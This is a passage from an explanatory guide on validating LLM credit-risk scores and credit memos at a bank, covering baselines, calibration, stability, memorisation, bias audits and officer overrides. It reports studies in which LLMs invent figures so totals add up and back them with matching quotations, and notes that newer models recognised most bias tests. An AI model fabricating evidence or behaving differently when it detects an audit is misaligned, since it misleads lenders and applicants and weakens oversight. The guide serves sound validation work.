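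An LLM's AUC means little without a baseline to compare it with. The traditional baseline is logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and converts the total into a probability. Another is boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The bank should train a baseline on older loans, then compare it with the LLM on the same set of newer ones. Splitting the loans at random instead usually makes a model look better than it is. On ten public credit datasets, *PaMIR* (2026) reports higher AUCs for both kinds of baseline with random splits than with loans taken in order of arrival. In one dataset, the AUC of boosted trees was 0.857 with a random split and 0.800 in order, although part of the gap may come from having fewer known outcomes early on. *PaMIR* also reports that logistic regression was slightly ahead with fewer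 than 300 known outcomes, and boosted trees with more, which can help the bank choose a baseline.

Testers must also give the LLM each file as it stood on the day of the application, because a later note such as "account passed to collections" would reveal the outcome it is meant to predict.

In three recent comparisons, conventional models ranked borrowers better than LLMs did. AlMarri et al. (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three open models to judge loans without giving them any solved examples. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave an LLM a few examples from a public dataset of credit-card customers. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told GPT to act as the borrower.

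| Study | Data | LLM's result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri et al. | Loan repayment records | AUC of 0.61 to 0.67 | Boosted trees, 0.73 |
| Datta and Prahallad | Credit-card defaults | AUC of 0.72 | Random forest, 0.79 |
| *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* | 10,000 test loans | AUC of 0.505 | Boosted trees, 0.643 |

The models that AlMarri et al. tested have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and today's best LLMs are far stronger, so the gap may have narrowed. But some evidence suggests that general strength doesn't help much with tables of numbers. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables of examples and asked it to classify new rows without running code. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the researchers added columns. From about 16 columns, it usually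 did no better than always guessing the most common class. They didn't use credit data, but a scorecard with 30 financial ratios is the kind of input on which the model did badly.

An LLM can also read the notes to the accounts or the owner's explanation of a bad year, which comparisons on tables leave out. This is a good reason for a second test, which compares the baseline alone with the baseline plus the LLM's score. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* includes a similar test for loan returns, in which the LLM's forecast added almost nothing to the conventional one. Datta and Prahallad instead put the random forest's probability into the LLM's prompt, which raised the LLM's AUC to 0.78, about the same as the forest's own. The LLM caught more of the actual defaulters, but a bank can also catch more by lowering the forest's cut-off.

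Small differences in AUC may be due to chance. With 300 defaulters among 10,000 loans, an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Comparing two models on the same loans narrows the margin because both are scored on the same hard cases, and the DeLong test is a standard way to do this. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), the test found a significant difference between a new type of logistic regression (AUC 0.8996) and a standard one (0.8902), but not between the new type and boosted trees (0.8940).

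An LLM fails this test if it ranks borrowers clearly less accurately than the baseline does. It probably also fails if the two tie, since the baseline is cheaper and easier to explain. Rescaling the LLM's PDs can't fix poor ranking. If the LLM fails, the bank should not use it to score borrowers, though it may use the LLM only to extract risk indicators from text if those indicators improve the baseline.

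### Do the probabilities match the defaults?

A model can have a good AUC even if its PDs are too high or too low. If a fault multiplies every PD by two-thirds, as in the earlier 10,000-loan example, the loans keep the same ranking. The AUC depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't change, but the calculated expected loss falls to two-thirds of its true value.

The Brier score does respond to such errors. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

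Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of loans, pᵢ is the PD of loan i, and yᵢ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

The raw Brier score is hard to interpret for loans that rarely default. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives 0.25 as the score for random guessing on evenly balanced questions. If 3% of borrowers default, a model that assigns 3% to everyone scores 0.0291, which looks excellent but involves no skill. A model that assigns 2% to everyone understates the expected loss by a third, yet its score of 0.0292 is only 0.0001 worse.

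*CredWise* (2026) also shows why a baseline matters. Recalibrating its boosted-tree model improved the Brier score on 2018 loans from 0.2157 to 0.1273 without changing the ranking of borrowers. Predicting the actual default rate of 15.75% for every borrower would have scored 0.1327, so the original model was much worse than this constant forecast and the recalibrated one was only about 4% better.

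Validators should therefore also group the loans by PD and compare expected with actual defaults. With every PD a third too low, the results might look like this:

| Model's average PD | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 2% | 3,500 | 70 | 105 |
| 6% | 1,500 | 90 | 135 |

Each group has 1.5 times as many defaults as expected, so multiplying every PD by 1.5 would correct the score. More often the error varies across the range of PDs, and the bank has to fit a curve that maps the model's PDs to actual default rates. It should fit the curve on one set of loans and check it on another.

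A real loan either defaults or doesn't, so nobody ever observes its true PD, and a group's average predicted PD can match its default rate even when the individual PDs are wrong. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated companies with exactly known default probabilities, each described in a short memo. One memo describes a healthcare business with strong cash flow whose three largest customers provide 80.7% of its revenue. The company's true PD is 12.3%. The test gave 16 models 25 memos with known outcomes and asked for the probabilities of new cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were the closest to the true probabilities on credit risk. This is encouraging for LLMs that read text, but the memos follow the simulation's rules, and a real borrower's file may leave out what matters most.

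Checking smaller groups can reveal hidden errors, such as a struggling industry with far more defaults than expected, but it also produces false alarms. In a group of 500 loans with a true PD of 3%, chance alone can easily produce from 7 to 23 defaults. Dai and colleagues found that one measure of subgroup calibration showed errors even when given the true probabilities. A validator who checks 20 industries should expect about one to look wrong by chance, and should retest that industry on other loans before changing anything.

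Poor calibration is the easiest failure to fix if the score ranks borrowers well by risk. If the errors are confined to one industry or loan size, the bank can use the score only for other loans. It should not use the score for pricing if the errors change direction from year to year, because a correction based on one year's errors would make the next year's default probabilities less accurate.

### Does the same file get the same answer?

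Unlike a conventional scorecard, an LLM may give different PDs for the same inputs. Developers can set its temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of tokens, to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

Suppose the bank treats a PD above 5% as a recommendation to decline. Validators could run each of 300 files ten times unchanged, then in ten different field orders (for example, with debt before revenue), and then in ten rewordings that a credit officer has confirmed mean the same. For each set of runs, they would count the files whose recommendation changes at least once. Each set should have the same number of runs, because more runs give a recommendation more chances to change. If the recommendation changes for 12% of files when the fields are reordered and for 4% when the runs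 are simply repeated, field order itself is affecting the recommendations.

A model's answers can depend heavily on the order in which information is presented. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, questions with fixed answer options and then shuffled the options. Across three datasets, Jev changed its answer in 6% to 20% of comparisons and Laya in 62% to 77%. Repeating identical requests moved Jev's probabilities only about a quarter as much as shuffling did. The questions involved sorting short texts, with only 30 examples per dataset, so the rates are weak evidence about credit files. But they show how much two models can differ on a property that the AUC doesn't measure. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found that LLMs that ranked search results equally well could still lead to different decisions when their inputs arrived in a different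 order.

Rewording may matter less, at least in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their instructions in a hiring test and found no effect on the gap between groups. Their initial analysis had suggested a large effect, but only because the runs they compared used different applications. The effect disappeared when they compared runs on the same applications. Credit validators should likewise use the same files in every set of runs. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when an LLM ranked four candidates together, the one listed first had a slight advantage. A lender can avoid this by scoring one applicant at a time.

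Even if none of 300 files changes, the true share of files that would change could still be as high as 1%, or 100 applicants in 10,000.

The bank can repair an unstable score by keeping the field order and wording constant, asking the supplier to keep the model version unchanged, and using the median of several runs. The median reduces random variation, but not a bias that a particular field order causes every time. If the remaining changes all involve PDs close to 5%, the bank can restrict the score by sending those cases to an officer without a recommendation. It should reject a score that moves the same borrower from 2% to 9%, because PDs far from 5% are then unreliable too.

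### Has the model seen the test before?

Researchers often test credit models on public datasets that textbooks and coding tutorials have reproduced for decades. An LLM may have seen this data during training, including the outcomes. A high AUC may then come from memorization, in which case it isn't evidence that the model can assess new borrowers. This is a form of look-ahead bias, which also affects market-risk forecasts.

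*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists German Credit, a widely used set of loan records, among the datasets with a high risk of memorisation. It also cites earlier work in which LLMs' performance on familiar tables fell to nearly random once researchers removed meaningful column names. This drop suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because an LLM can legitimately use a heading such as "months since last missed payment", and its accuracy could fall simply because it has lost that information.

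*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes two checks that are more direct: show the LLM a few rows and ask it to name the columns, or ask it to reproduce the dataset's header and first rows. When the researchers tried this with a public heart-disease dataset, GPT-4o recovered the column names accurately. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt, then asked for the labels of rows from that class. A method that learns only from the examples can't give a label it has never seen, so it should score zero, and all eight conventional methods did. But Claude Opus 4.6 labelled two famous datasets almost perfectly. For loans, a validator would need to replace "default" and "repaid" with neutral labels and disguise the column names, because an LLM has learned in training that some borrowers default and could give that label without seeing an example.

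The best protection is to test on the bank's own loans, which should not be in any public training data. The LLM's training data may still include news about some borrowers, such as a well-known local company that later went bankrupt, so validators should remove names and other identifying details. Testing on loans made after the training data ends would also solve this, but their outcomes take a year to arrive, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

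Here the test is at fault, so the bank should discard the result and repeat the test on clean data. If the bank has none, it can restrict the LLM to a trial in which it scores new applicants but officers never see the PDs, which will provide a fair test after a year. If the LLM does well on public data and poorly on private loans, the bank should rely on the private result and reject the score.

### Does it treat equal applicants equally?

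In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM treats Black and white mortgage applicants differently. They took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, changing only the stated race (Black or white) and the credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications and at what interest rate. Because each application appeared with both races at every credit score, any average gap in approvals or interest rates between Black and white applicants had to come from the race label.

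GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points reduced approval recommendations by about as much. The gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, they reached 13.3 points for approval and 0.47 points for the interest rate, and the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over a typical 30-year mortgage. All eight LLMs tested, from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

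Real lenders would rarely give an LLM the applicant's race, so the researchers also tested less direct signals of it. Names that most people associate with Black Americans lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Naming the city with the state's largest share of Black residents, rather than the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points.

Differences in risk don't appear to justify the gaps. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans with known outcomes, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. Slides that Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title show that, after allowing for credit quality, the interest rates the LLM suggested for the two groups did not differ significantly when its input omitted race. When the input included race, the suggested rates were 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers. However, all 1,000 loans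 had been approved, so they can't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

Bowen and colleagues then added the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. On the average loan of $334,000, the remaining gap is still about $470 in the first year. Telling the LLM to comply with fair-lending laws instead removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

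Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer audits have found much less. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open Google model, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job candidates, borrowers and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between racial groups in any of the three fields.

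Progress is the most likely explanation, but neither audit repeats the original experiment. Both used only names to signal race, which had produced the smaller gaps in 2024, and neither tested recommended interest rates, which had shown the most consistent gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic loan profiles, and their least sensitive comparison could miss gaps several times larger than the 1.3-point effect of names in the earlier study. The newer models also identified obvious bias tests most of the time, so validators should vary other details between applications to make a test harder to spot.

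Bias can also change direction from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding ones and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. A bank therefore can't assume that a supplier's next model will pass just because the last one did. A model that passes may also still be biased on other prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann found that their model still carried information about race internally, and that reworded prompts or a small amount of extra training could bring biased decisions back.

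The example bank could vary the owner's name and address on real small-business files and compare the PDs. It should include many weak applicants, since the gaps were widest among them. It also needs enough files to detect a gap. Bowen and colleagues calculated that detecting a 3.7-point difference in approvals would take 962 applications per group. The simplest way to fix a gap is to remove names and addresses before the LLM sees the file, though other details may still hint at the owner's race. If a gap remains only in suggested interest rates, the bank can restrict the LLM to PDs and set prices by a fixed formula. If equal businesses still get different PDs, the bank should reject the score.

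Validators have to rerun the earlier tests after any repair. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias also lowered the rates it suggested for white applicants by about 0.11 points, although nothing about those applicants had changed. A similar shift in a PD score would upset the calibration that the validators had just approved.

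## Reviewing credit files: the errors people catch and when they should override

A score can pass every test on past loans and still be wrong about the next applicant. Suppose a food distributor asks the example bank for a loan. The LLM reads three years of accounts, the tax returns and the distributor's existing loan agreements. It copies the main figures into a table, drafts a credit memo and estimates a PD of 2%. A credit officer has to decide whether to rely on the table, the memo and the PD.

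How the officer can find a mistake depends on what kind it is. The officer can catch a misread figure by comparing the table with the accounts. If the LLM copied a figure correctly but used it wrongly, the officer needs accounting judgment to notice. The file may not mention that the distributor is about to lose its largest customer, so the officer has to know the business to catch that omission.

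### Checking the figures against the accounts

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about figures in the filings of 45 large US companies. Each model had to name the page and quote the passage containing the figure. Software then checked that the quotation was on that page and included the number. In the basic setup, the best model gave a correct answer with valid evidence 83% of the time and the worst 17%. Results also depended heavily on where the figure was:

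| Location or type of figure | Correct, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79% |
| Per-share figures and unusual units | 51% |
| Results of business segments | 46% |
| Running text | 41% |

Depending on the model and setup, between 16 and 167 of every 1,000 answers were wrong but passed all the software's checks, so a table of 60 figures might contain one to ten such errors. In the basic setup, 57% of these errors had the right digits at the wrong scale, such as thousands read as millions, and 30% came from another period or column of the correct line. One model, for example, quoted the right line of a Bank of America filing but took its figure from the neighbouring column. Similarly, *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports that many systems found the right table but read the wrong row, or found the right company but missed the period.

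A link to the correct page is therefore weak evidence that a figure is right. The officer also has to read the column heading and the note that gives the units. A scale error is easy to spot if it gives a distributor with 60 employees revenue of $14,000, but a figure from the wrong year's column is harder to notice, because last year's $12.9 million looks as reasonable as this year's $14.1 million.

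Reviewers need to check separately whether each number is positive or negative, because the error rates above leave out sign mistakes. Nandula did not grade signs because filings display negative values inconsistently. Accountants often put negative numbers in brackets, and an LLM that drops the brackets from a $240,000 loss overstates earnings by $480,000.

An LLM may also supply a figure that the documents don't contain. In one example from *LAVA* (2026), a system invented an amount so that the items added up to the stated total. In another, it filled in a missing start date with the payment date. When Nandula asked the ten models for figures that weren't on the pages, in about 6% of cases they invented one and backed it with a quotation that passed the checks.

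Simple arithmetic checks catch some of these errors. The system in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) tests whether subtotals match their rows and whether total assets equal liabilities plus equity. Such tests would often expose a single wrong digit, such as the 21,829,000 that a model reported for 21,429,000 in *FinCriticalED* (2025). But they miss amounts invented to fit the total, and they miss a balance sheet that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 throughout, because it still balances. Checks that compare claims with their sources can miss small differences. *FinGround* (2026) reports that its detector caught only 71% of invented values within 5% of the true value, in a test of 50 claims.

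Sending a failed answer back to the LLM can result in more wrong answers passing the checks. In Nandula's test, a second attempt raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and it significantly increased that number for four models. Some models evidently found a line that contained their wrong number. Letting a model reason at length before answering reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five of the ranked models that offered this option.

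Nandula's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and a bank would probably use something stronger. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four more capable systems, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 1,440 memos from companies' official filings. Only 1.2% to 1.8% of the memos' 77,272 claims contradicted the filings. Yet between 37% and 41% of each system's memos contained at least one such claim, because each memo made about 50 or 60 of them. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a memo would be

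P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the error rate per claim and n the number of claims. With 50 claims and an error rate of 1.3%, that is nearly half. The observed shares were lower because errors tended to fall in the same memos.

The investment memos covered large listed companies, and a small distributor's accounts may be harder to read. Luo and colleagues also audited the claims that the automatic checker had accepted but left the results blank, so the true error rate could be higher. Still, the results suggest that an officer should expect many memos to contain a factual error even when almost every sentence is right.

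A false statement that something is missing is particularly hard to check because there is no cited page to open, so the officer has to search the documents. One system wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. In three sections of its memo on the retailer Home Depot, it wrote that comparable sales growth was not disclosed, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

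Officers won't check 50 claims with equal care, so it makes sense to start with the figures that determine the decision. Calculations also deserve attention, because *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy on financial spreadsheets fell from about 89% for simple lookups to about 20% for complex aggregations. The bank can avoid many of these errors by having ordinary software calculate the ratios from figures the officer has checked.

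### A recurring cost treated as a one-off

Suppose the distributor's figures all match the accounts. The memo can still be wrong about whether the business can afford the loan. Lenders commonly judge this by the debt service coverage ratio:

Debt service coverage ratio = annual cash flow available for debt payments / interest and principal due that year

The distributor has cash flow of $1.2 million. With the new loan, it would owe $1.0 million a year, so its ratio of cash flow to debt payments would be 1.20, below the bank's minimum of 1.25. The memo reports 1.50, which would meet the minimum.

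The difference comes from a $0.3 million expense labelled "warehouse transition costs", which the LLM treated as a one-off and added back to cash flow. A lender can legitimately add back a cost that may not recur, such as flood repairs, to see what the business earns in a normal year. The warehouse cost does recur, so it should not have been added back.

| | LLM's memo | After the officer's check |
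|---|---|---|
| Cash flow before adjustments | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost added back as one-off | $0.3 million | None |
| Adjusted cash flow | $1.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Debt service | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Coverage ratio | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Meets the 1.25 minimum? | Yes | No |

The officer finds the error by listing every adjustment and looking for a similar cost in earlier years. The previous year's accounts show $0.31 million for "temporary storage", and those of the year before show $0.29 million for "relocation expenses". A search for "warehouse transition" would have missed both because the names differ. But the notes describe the same rented overflow space each time, and a cost that recurs for three years at about the same amount is a normal operating cost.

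The officer should also work out how much of the adjustment the loan depends on. A ratio of 1.25 requires cash flow of $1.25 million, so at least $50,000 of the $0.3 million would have to be one-off. If the owner can produce invoices for $50,000 of moving costs that won't recur, the loan just meets the policy. Otherwise, the bank could offer a smaller or longer loan that cuts annual payments by $40,000 to $0.96 million, which would bring the ratio to 1.25 with cash flow of $1.2 million.

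There is some direct evidence that LLMs make this kind of mistake. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications and examined 36 questions about bank transactions on which Google's Gemini had reasoned wrongly. In a third of them, Gemini had wrongly included or left out a transaction because of its description. The test covered household finances, and a breakdown of 36 failures doesn't show how often such failures occur, but the mistake is much like adding back a cost because of its name.

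The same $0.3 million could hide a breach of a covenant, a condition in a loan agreement. For example, the distributor may have promised another lender to keep its coverage ratio above 1.25 after any new borrowing. Using a ratio of 1.50, the LLM reports that the new loan is allowed. At 1.20, the loan would breach the agreement, and the other lender might be entitled to demand early repayment.

The ratio also depends on how the agreement defines cash flow. If the definition deducts the $0.1 million that the owners take out each year, the ratio is 1.10. Luo and colleagues found memos that confused operating cash flow with free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending. An officer should therefore recalculate each covenant from the wording of the agreement instead of relying on the memo's ratio.

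A second LLM could review the memo, but there is limited evidence that this would work. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that leading LLMs had serious difficulty finding 4,123 errors that financial experts had marked in 973 documents. *The More the Better?* (2026) tested LLM reviewers on 300 credit memos with known defects, such as a monthly income of NT$23,200 in one sentence and NT$46,900 in another. By design, the test excluded omissions, errors about outside facts and matters of judgment. An LLM reviewer might therefore catch a memo that contradicts itself, but this memo is consistent. It adds back the cost, explains why and calculates 1.50 correctly.

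### What the file leaves out

Now suppose the officer phones the owner and learns that a supermarket chain, the distributor's largest customer, will switch to another supplier in March. Losing this customer would cut annual cash flow by $0.3 million and lower the coverage ratio to 0.90, so the distributor could no longer make its payments out of cash flow. The accounts, which end in December, do not show this.

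Officers can also learn things that favour a borrower. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose officers meet each applicant online for about half an hour. The officers' comments cover matters such as relations with suppliers, the reasons for a lawsuit and whether a son or daughter would help with payments.

These findings call for different responses. If the officer finds a wrong unit or a doubtful adjustment, the bank should correct the input and run the score again, because the PD of 2% was based on a ratio of 1.50. If the PD barely moves when the ratio drops to 1.20, the validators need to know. News that a customer is leaving is a better reason for an override. The officer could type it into the prompt, but the validators tested the score on files without such notes, so nobody knows how reliable the score would be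 with them.

Lending at a ratio of 1.20, below the bank's minimum of 1.25, needs approval as a policy exception, whatever the model recommends.

### When overrides improve lending

The best evidence that lenders can improve on a model comes from an experiment on trade credit, the credit suppliers give when they let customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a credit-scoring platform that 428 suppliers used. Its neural network predicted late payment and recommended a credit line for each customer. In late November 2018, the platform gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended line and told them to use their expertise and private information.

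Suppliers who had the slider departed further from the recommendations. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios fell by 13% more than for the others. The benefit came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. For listed companies and for private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. Among customers with many competing suppliers, late payment got worse, perhaps because suppliers accepted more risk to win sales.

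Late payment here meant a bill up to 30 days overdue, which is far short of what banks call default. The other suppliers could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Even so, because assignment was random, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

A much larger experiment in car lending seems to point the other way. In Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), *Rise of the Machines*, a US lender randomly assigned applications either to human underwriters or to an automated system. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The experiment covered about two million applications, which led to 140,000 loans, according to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021. The gap in default rates was 1.6 percentage points, and the system charged 0.44 points more interest, which contributed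 to its higher profit. According to the paper's published abstract, people did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. The car lender's underwriters made decisions in place of the model, while Costello's suppliers adjusted a model's recommendations. Suppliers also deal with their customers regularly and may learn things that no database contains. An underwriter who works from roughly the same application as the model has less to add, and models tend to be better at weighing many figures at once.

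Incentives can also skew human decisions. The car lender imposed stricter terms on high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Among loans just below that limit, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower for automated loans than for human-approved ones. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for these loans and had good reason to favour risky borrowers who just qualified for the easier terms. The example bank's minimum ratio of 1.25 could create a similar incentive. An officer with a lending target may accept a $60,000 adjustment that raises a ratio from 1.20 to 1.26, so auditors should look for an unusual number of loans just above the minimum.

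The lender that Chen and colleagues studied works more like the example bank, with an AI system making recommendations and officers deciding. In 2024 the officers' changes improved the estimated profit on 52% of loans but reduced it on average, by 0.5% of the amount lent, because a minority of loans did very badly. Officers added more value when their comments contained facts about the borrower's family, suppliers or legal disputes. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, were tired or didn't know the industry. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly in officers' evaluations. Information about borrowers then became more valuable, and most of the incentive problems shrank.

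The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans. Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit on those loans as if the lender had made them on the AI's suggested terms. Their main comparison therefore tests whether officers chose better amounts, rates and terms than the AI would have, and provides little evidence on whether they were right to override its refusals.

Encouraging officers to question a recommendation may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which this made loan decisions more accurate and fairer. But questioning a PD doesn't always mean changing it. The evidence favours overrides by officers who can name a relevant fact that the model lacked. An officer who merely feels that a 2% PD should be 3% should keep the model's figure, since, as the earlier example showed, nobody can see that difference in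 a single file.

### Italian banks before and during Covid

One might most expect people to improve on a model during a sudden crisis, because a model trained on ordinary years has no data on crises. Khoei (2026) proposes this as a reason many car lenders still use human underwriters.

*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), offers indirect evidence by comparing Italian banks that used AI in credit scoring with banks that didn't. The sample starts with 124 banks, nine of which used AI, and covers about 170,000 firms in 2019 and 2020. Each firm borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter.

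They estimated how lending changed with the length of the relationship between bank and firm. A long relationship gives a bank time to learn things that don't appear in the firm's accounts. The table shows, in percentage points, the effect on ordinary term loans when the relationship is about 2.7 times as long, such as eight years instead of three.

| | Banks without AI | Banks with AI |
|---|---|---|
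| Quarterly loan growth, 2019 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| Quarterly loan growth, 2020 | +0.91 | +0.65 |
| Interest rate, 2019 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Interest rate, 2020 | +0.07 | +0.05 |

At banks without AI, customers with longer relationships had slower loan growth in 2019 but faster growth in 2020, when firms urgently needed cash. At banks with AI, the effect of relationship length hardly changed between the two years. Long-standing customers of these banks therefore got no extra help when Covid arrived, although they had received better terms before. The difference between the two kinds of bank was not statistically significant in 2020.

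The study measures loan volumes and interest rates. It has no data on overrides or on whether the loans defaulted, so it doesn't establish that people supported good customers in a crisis while machines did not. Banks that adopted AI may also have differed in how they managed customer relationships. State guarantees covered many of the loans made in 2020, so lending more to existing customers could have reflected either good judgment or low risk to the bank.

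*How Artificial Intelligence reshapes the effects of relationship lending* (2025), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that an €0.8 million rise in a firm's operating earnings was associated with a 1.0% increase in quarterly loan growth at banks with AI and 0.4% at banks without it. If AI makes lending follow reported earnings more closely, a wrong adjustment to a firm's earnings, such as the distributor's, could do more damage.

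### Why older scoring systems are only a partial guide

Costello's suppliers used a neural network that predicted late payment from trade and financial data. The car lender introduced its automated system in 2013, and the Italian data end in 2020, so both predate the current generation of LLMs. The Chinese lender's system uses LLMs for part of its analysis, but it relies mostly on conventional machine learning, and Chen and colleagues don't separate the two.

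The people in these studies mostly helped by supplying information that the model lacked, and they have less of it to add when an LLM reads the whole file. But an LLM can make errors that a conventional score doesn't, such as wrongly treating a cost as a one-off or inventing a figure to complete a total. Officers who review the LLM's work can catch those errors, but the lending studies don't measure how much that helps.

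An LLM's output also includes an explanation of its figures, whereas the slider showed only a recommended credit line. A convincing paragraph about warehouse transition costs could make an officer less likely to question the 1.50 (automation bias), or it could help the officer notice an assumption that isn't visible in a score alone. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Two registered trials may provide more direct evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* would give randomly selected loan officers an assistant built on general AI models and the bank's past lending data. Castro (2026), *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, studies a bank that has introduced a generative AI tool for credit assessment. In half of the branches, a designated employee will help colleagues use the tool, and the researchers will measure the quality of officers' decisions. This second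 trial will test whether support helps officers use the tool, which is a narrower question than whether officers improve on its output.

### Recording overrides and checking whether they worked

In the meantime, a bank's own records are the best way to find out whether its officers improve on its LLM. They have to contain the right information from the start. Costello's platform did not save suppliers' slider movements, so the researchers had to infer them from how much credit the suppliers gave. The Basel rules described earlier already expect banks to record overrides and track those loans separately. For an LLM score, the following rules would make the records usable:

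- Save the model's original PD, the model version, the prompt and the input figures before anyone changes them.
- Log corrections separately from overrides. Removing the $0.3 million adjustment and rerunning the score is a correction, and counting these shows how often the LLM misreads files.
- Record the officer's own PD or risk grade, and any change to the loan's amount, interest rate or term. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, changes in amount accounted for 89% of the explained variation in the profit that officers added or lost. Approving loans that the AI would have refused accounted for very little.
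- State the fact behind the override, where it came from and when. "Owner said on 3 February that the supermarket contract ends in March" is something a colleague can check, unlike "strong management".
- Note any personal connection to the borrower, and have a second person approve the override if there is one.
- Complete the record before the bank makes the loan, and keep later additions separate, so that nobody can improve the reason once the outcome is known.

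For each group of overrides, the bank can then compare the defaults the model predicted, the defaults the officers predicted and the defaults that occurred. Suppose officers approve loans that the model would have declined for having PDs above 5%. The model's average PD for these loans is 8%, the officers' is 5%, and the actual default rate turns out to be 5.5%.

| Loans approved against the model | Model expected | Officers expected | Actual defaults |
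|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 55 |

With 200 loans, the result is only weak evidence in the officers' favour. If the model's 8% were right, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of 11 or fewer defaults. With 1,000 loans, 55 defaults would be very unlikely at a true rate of 8%. The example bank may need several years to collect 1,000 overrides, and a dozen are too few to judge an individual officer.

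A result like this would show that officers had chosen well among the loans the model would have declined, but not that the model's 5% limit was too strict for the other applicants, because the officers presumably approved the most promising cases. The bank should also check whether the officers attached conditions, such as a guarantee or a smaller loan, that could have prevented some defaults.

Officers who correctly judge that borrowers will default less often than the model predicted can still lose money by charging too little interest. If the bank loses 45% on each default, a default rate of 5.5% costs it about 2.5% of the amount lent in a year, and the interest has to cover that. Chen and colleagues found that officers' interest rates averaged 14.5%, compared with the 18.2% that the AI recommended.

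The bank should separately analyse overrides that are stricter than the model. If an officer raises the probability of default but the bank still makes the loan, the bank can compare both estimates with how the borrower repays. If the officer turns down a borrower the model would have accepted, the bank gets no repayment record. Credit bureau data may show how the applicant fared with another lender, though that lender may have offered different terms. The bank could also approve a small random sample of these applicants for limited amounts, leaving out cases such as suspected fraud. Without one of these sources, the bank cannot tell whether an officer is rejecting good borrowers or bad ones.

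## Giving applicants accurate reasons and a human decision

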